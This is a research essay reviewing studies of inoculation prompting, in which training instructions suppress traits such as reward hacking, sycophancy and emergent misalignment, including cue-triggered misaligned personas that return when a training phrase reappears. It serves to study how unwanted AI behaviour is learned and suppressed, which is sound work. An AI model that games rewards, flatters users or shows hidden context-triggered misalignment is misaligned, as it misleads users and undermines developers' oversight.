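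The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In the arithmetic experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" removed much of the effect. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a rebuilt version of the same task and found that inoculated models rarely gave genuine corrections when users were wrong, which suggests that weakening an unwanted behaviour is easier than replacing it with a good one.

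Both teams trained models on example answers, whereas agents usually learn from rewards for their own attempts. In a 2025 study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried inoculation in the company's production reinforcement learning, and Dubiński and colleagues report that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and others in which similar instructions reduced cheating during reinforcement learning. So the technique can also work in reinforcement learning, though the most detailed evidence comes from training on examples.

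### Is a self-image involved?

The case for self-attribution is easiest to see as a problem of inference. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time, and a decent one only 1 percent of the time. After seeing one piece of insecure code, the observer should put the chance of malice at

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.72$$

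If somebody had asked for insecure code, a decent assistant might write it half the time, just as a malicious one would, so the chance that the assistant is malicious would stay at 5 percent. Bem reasoned the same way about a child and a ribbon, but without numbers. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar, that the instruction accounts for the malice in the training answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become malicious in general. One of their datasets, which contained harmless but odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, fits this account. It also made the model misaligned unless the training prompts called the model malicious.

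But nobody has shown that the network makes any such inference, and a simpler explanation predicts much the same results. Fine-tuning makes each word of an example answer more likely by pushing up its score, and the size of the push is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the word. Without an instruction, the model might give a Spanish word a probability of 0.001, so the push is 0.999. With an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might be 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. The model learns little about Spanish because it was already doing what the example showed. Tan and colleagues also describe the effect this way, saying that the instruction makes the answer less surprising.

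They tested this by giving an arbitrary phrase a meaning. They first taught a model to speak German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". When they then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, the model did not start speaking German as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made the model speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt kept German from spreading only after the model had learned to respond to it in German, as the simpler account predicts.

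Another result is hard to reconcile with self-attribution. Tan and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls. The training raised how often the model named the owl as its favourite animal from 10 to 25 percent. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented the increase, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Being told that it hated owls gave the model no reason to favour them, so the instruction seems to have worked because it mentioned owls.

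Wichers and colleagues turned the simpler account into a formula:

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Here $\Delta T$ is how much training changes a trait when the instruction is absent, $T^*$ is the level of the trait that training favours, and $T_s$ is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction. The factor $k$ measures how well the change carries over to ordinary prompts, and was usually close to 1 in the tests.

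Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 for playfulness, and the training answers score 80. Ordinary training raises the model's score by 60 points, to 80. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to 75, training with that instruction adds only 5 points, and the model scores 25 once the instruction is removed. If the instruction brings it to 90, training lowers its playfulness by 10 points, and without the instruction it scores 10, below where it started.

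The last case matters because most inoculation results resemble the undermining effect less closely than they first seem to. An inoculated model usually shows less of a trait than a model trained without the instruction, but no less than the original model did. It has failed to learn something, whereas the nursery children lost an interest they already had. Wichers and colleagues did find one trait that fell below its original level, as the formula predicts. But there the instruction made the model overdo the trait, so training reduced it, which is a poor match for overjustification.

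The formula also predicts that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training, the better it should protect against that trait. This held in four tests, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed in a fifth, where none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat but several worked anyway. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, one member of the project says the team's original theory was about matching instructions to the behaviour that training rewards. This person now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the examples, so training does not strengthen a "reward hacking persona". A persona is at least something like a self-image, but here the instruction works by changing the model's behaviour, which does not require the model to reflect on why it behaved that way.

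### Behaviour tied to a context

A rival explanation needs neither a self-image nor a relevant instruction. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model may learn to treat that sentence as a cue and show the trait only after it. The trait would then fade without the sentence.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven experimental setups based on those of Tan's and Wichers's teams. Besides the usual inoculation instructions, they tried irrelevant ones, such as a sentence about how Venus spins. The irrelevant instructions gave no reason for any trait, yet they suppressed some traits at least moderately in five setups. They had the opposite effect in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, and the results of the coding experiment were inconclusive. The usual instructions often suppressed traits the researchers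 wanted to keep as well as those they wanted to remove.

If a fixed cue is responsible, varying its wording should help. Riché and Warncke replaced the single instruction with up to thousands of paraphrases, and the wanted traits often came back, but in most setups the unwanted ones did too. They also found that some instructions called for everything the examples contained. A model that follows such an instruction has almost nothing left to learn from the examples, which is different from learning one trait and not another. They trained only one model for each result, so the individual comparisons are unreliable, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

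If a behaviour is tied to a context, it should return when that context returns. Dubiński and colleagues tested this in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Earlier researchers had found such models harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the prompt resembled a teacher's request. For GPT-4o, only 0.3 percent of answers to these teacher-like prompts were misaligned.

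In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on personal details that matched Hitler's biography. The training questions shared an unusual format, and when asked questions in that format, the trained model called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most runs, but the rate rose to nearly 100 percent when the instruction was also present during testing. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. If the model had treated the original instruction as a reason for the behaviour, reversing its meaning should have stopped the behaviour. The result fits better with the instruction acting as a cue, which can still work when most of the words are the same.

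Reinforcement learning may be less prone to this, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written when instructed to. The same instruction later triggered broader misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. Reworded and opposite instructions no longer triggered it. With a different model, however, training on its own answers did not clearly help.

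The context explanation is also incomplete. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, relevant instructions reduced misalignment more than placebo instructions did. Some of the protection also remained when the instruction was present during testing, which is when a behaviour tied to that cue should be strongest. Riché and Warncke themselves believe that, when inoculation works well, it mostly acts on the targeted trait. The evidence supports a mixture of two effects, in proportions that vary with the setup: the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, and the model learns to tie the behaviour to the instruction. So far, the evidence can be explained without assuming that the model draws conclusions about its own motives.

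### From unwanted traits to useful steps

Most of these experiments tried to remove unwanted behaviour, such as cheating, flattery or malice. Crowding out concerns behaviour that people want, so the closest evidence comes from cases where inoculation accidentally damaged wanted traits. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful, while instructing it to be playful. The instruction kept the model from learning playfulness, as they intended, but also from learning empathy. Their explanation is that playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction had already brought out some of the empathy that training was supposed to teach.

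This suggests that a developer who starts every training prompt with "inspect the footage before editing" might get an agent that inspects less when a user leaves the sentence out. Varying the wording or omitting it from some prompts should reduce the risk. But this risk comes from an instruction rather than a reward, so it would exist even if training had never rewarded inspection.

To find out whether a *reward* can act as an outside reason, researchers could train film-editing agents with the same step scores but different prompts. One prompt would announce that inspections earn points, another would add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and a third would add nothing. All the agents would then edit without the added sentences. If the agent told about the points inspected least, the effect would depend on what the announcement said, and not just on its removal. To count as crowding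 out, that agent's inspections would also have to fall below those of an agent trained without step scores. Even then, researchers would have to rule out a simpler explanation, that the announcement made the agent inspect more from the start and so left it with less to learn.

A step score that isn't in the prompt is more like the surprise ribbon, which didn't reduce the children's interest. The agent doesn't know about the score while it works, so the score can't be its reason for inspecting. If the self-attribution account is right, an unannounced step score should be equally harmless. The film editor's unfinished edits would then need another explanation, and the limited number of turns is one.
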